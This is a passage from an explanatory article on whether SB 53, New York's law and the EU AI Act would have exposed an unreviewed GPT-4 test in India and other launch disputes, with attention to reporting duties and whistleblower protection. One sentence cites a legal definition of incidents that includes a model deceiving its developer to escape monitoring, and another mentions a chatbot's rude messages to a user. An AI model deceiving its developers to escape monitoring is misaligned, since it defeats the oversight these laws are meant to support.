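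It is less clear whether Microsoft would have to report. The duty falls on a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. If Microsoft qualified, the duty might also apply when it deployed OpenAI's model. Otherwise, it would owe no report, and OpenAI could say that the launch was Microsoft's.

If OpenAI did have to publish a report, it would have to give the model's release date and summarise the risk assessments, their results and any involvement by outside evaluators. To detect a bypass, an outsider would also need the date on which reviewers approved the model, but the report need not include that date or even state that they approved it. The only retention rule in these provisions requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the full version for five years.

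A team that forgot or evaded the review might also fail to file the report. The missing report would be evidence of a breach, but only to someone who knew about the launch. An auditor who starts from the approval files has the same problem, because launches that skipped review may not appear there.

One strong provision of SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they review risk assessments as part of the decision to deploy, so skipping a review that a developer commits to in its framework is illegal. But the law enforces only what is in the framework. OpenAI's published frameworks do not mention the DSB, so a launch today without the DSB's approval would break SB 53 only if it broke a commitment that is in them. Companies can also change their frameworks before telling the public, since they have 30 days to publish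 a material change and the reasons for it.

Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The lower figure is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe the fuller duties. Legislators also exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Even without that exemption, the ban on false statements would probably not have covered Microsoft's false denial about India, which concerned the model a search engine had used. The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework.

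Nobody would have had to report the Indian test as an incident either. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Rude messages to a user and missed reviews do not qualify.

### Would a whistleblower speak sooner?

SB 53 makes the biggest difference to someone like the employee who approached McCauley. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. If a company retaliates, the employee can sue, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The Act also bars contracts that would stop covered employees from making protected reports, so a company could not use an agreement like OpenAI's to block them.

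The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage risk, so an engineer on the Bing project who noticed the missing approval might not qualify. The amendments removed contractors. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that there is a specific and substantial danger to the public or that the developer has broken the Act. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified for Musk, did not think the Indian test posed a huge risk, so a whistleblower would have had to rely on a breach of the Act. A breach is uncertain because OpenAI's frameworks do not mention the DSB.

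The Act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to a newspaper, which is how the Indian test became public. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's yearly summaries of incidents are anonymised. If the same thing happened today, a state official might hear about it within weeks, but the public could wait as long as before.

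### New York and the EU

New York's law would add little. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as "replicated" there. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but a missed review is not a serious incident under either law. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was stricter about records. It would have made developers keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use and five years after that. But it would not have required a record of who had approved the launch.

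The EU's rules are the strongest of the three as written. They would have covered GPT-4, because they presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. If the rules had existed in 2022 and OpenAI had been planning a European release, the Commission would probably have known about GPT-4 around the time Microsoft got it.

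The EU duty to report on safety would not have revealed the India test, because it begins when a developer places a model on the EU market, and a test confined to Indian users does not do that. The report would have been due when Bing's new chatbot reached Europeans in February 2023, and it would have covered the model's risks and safeguards, not earlier trials abroad.

If the trial had been in Ireland instead, the result could have been very different. Under the EU AI Act, a free trial counts as making a model available if it is part of a commercial activity, and the exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The developer would have had to give the AI Office a safety report that included its reasons for going ahead. The Commission could have demanded the underlying documents and fined the company for a misleading answer. EU whistleblower law has covered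 breaches of the Act since August 2026. It protects former employees and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press after the authorities have failed to act. Kokotajlo would have had a much better claim to protection in Ireland than in California.

### The other launches

These laws would change the ChatGPT case least. None of them requires a chief executive to tell the board about a launch. A public safety report on launch day would have informed the directors at the same time as the public, but GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was too small to meet California's threshold.

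Today's laws would do more about a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Murati could have checked Altman's claim against that published rule, although the rule would govern the public report and not necessarily the internal review. Altman's message to her might even have raised a question under the law's ban on false statements about compliance, which is not expressly limited to public statements. No court appears to have decided whether the ban covers what one executive tells another.

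Congressional Republicans and the AI industry have pushed for a federal law that would override state rules on AI, The New Republic reports. Unless such a law included similar duties, a developer in San Francisco would no longer have to publish a report before a launch or follow its own framework, and the European rules would still not apply to a test in India.
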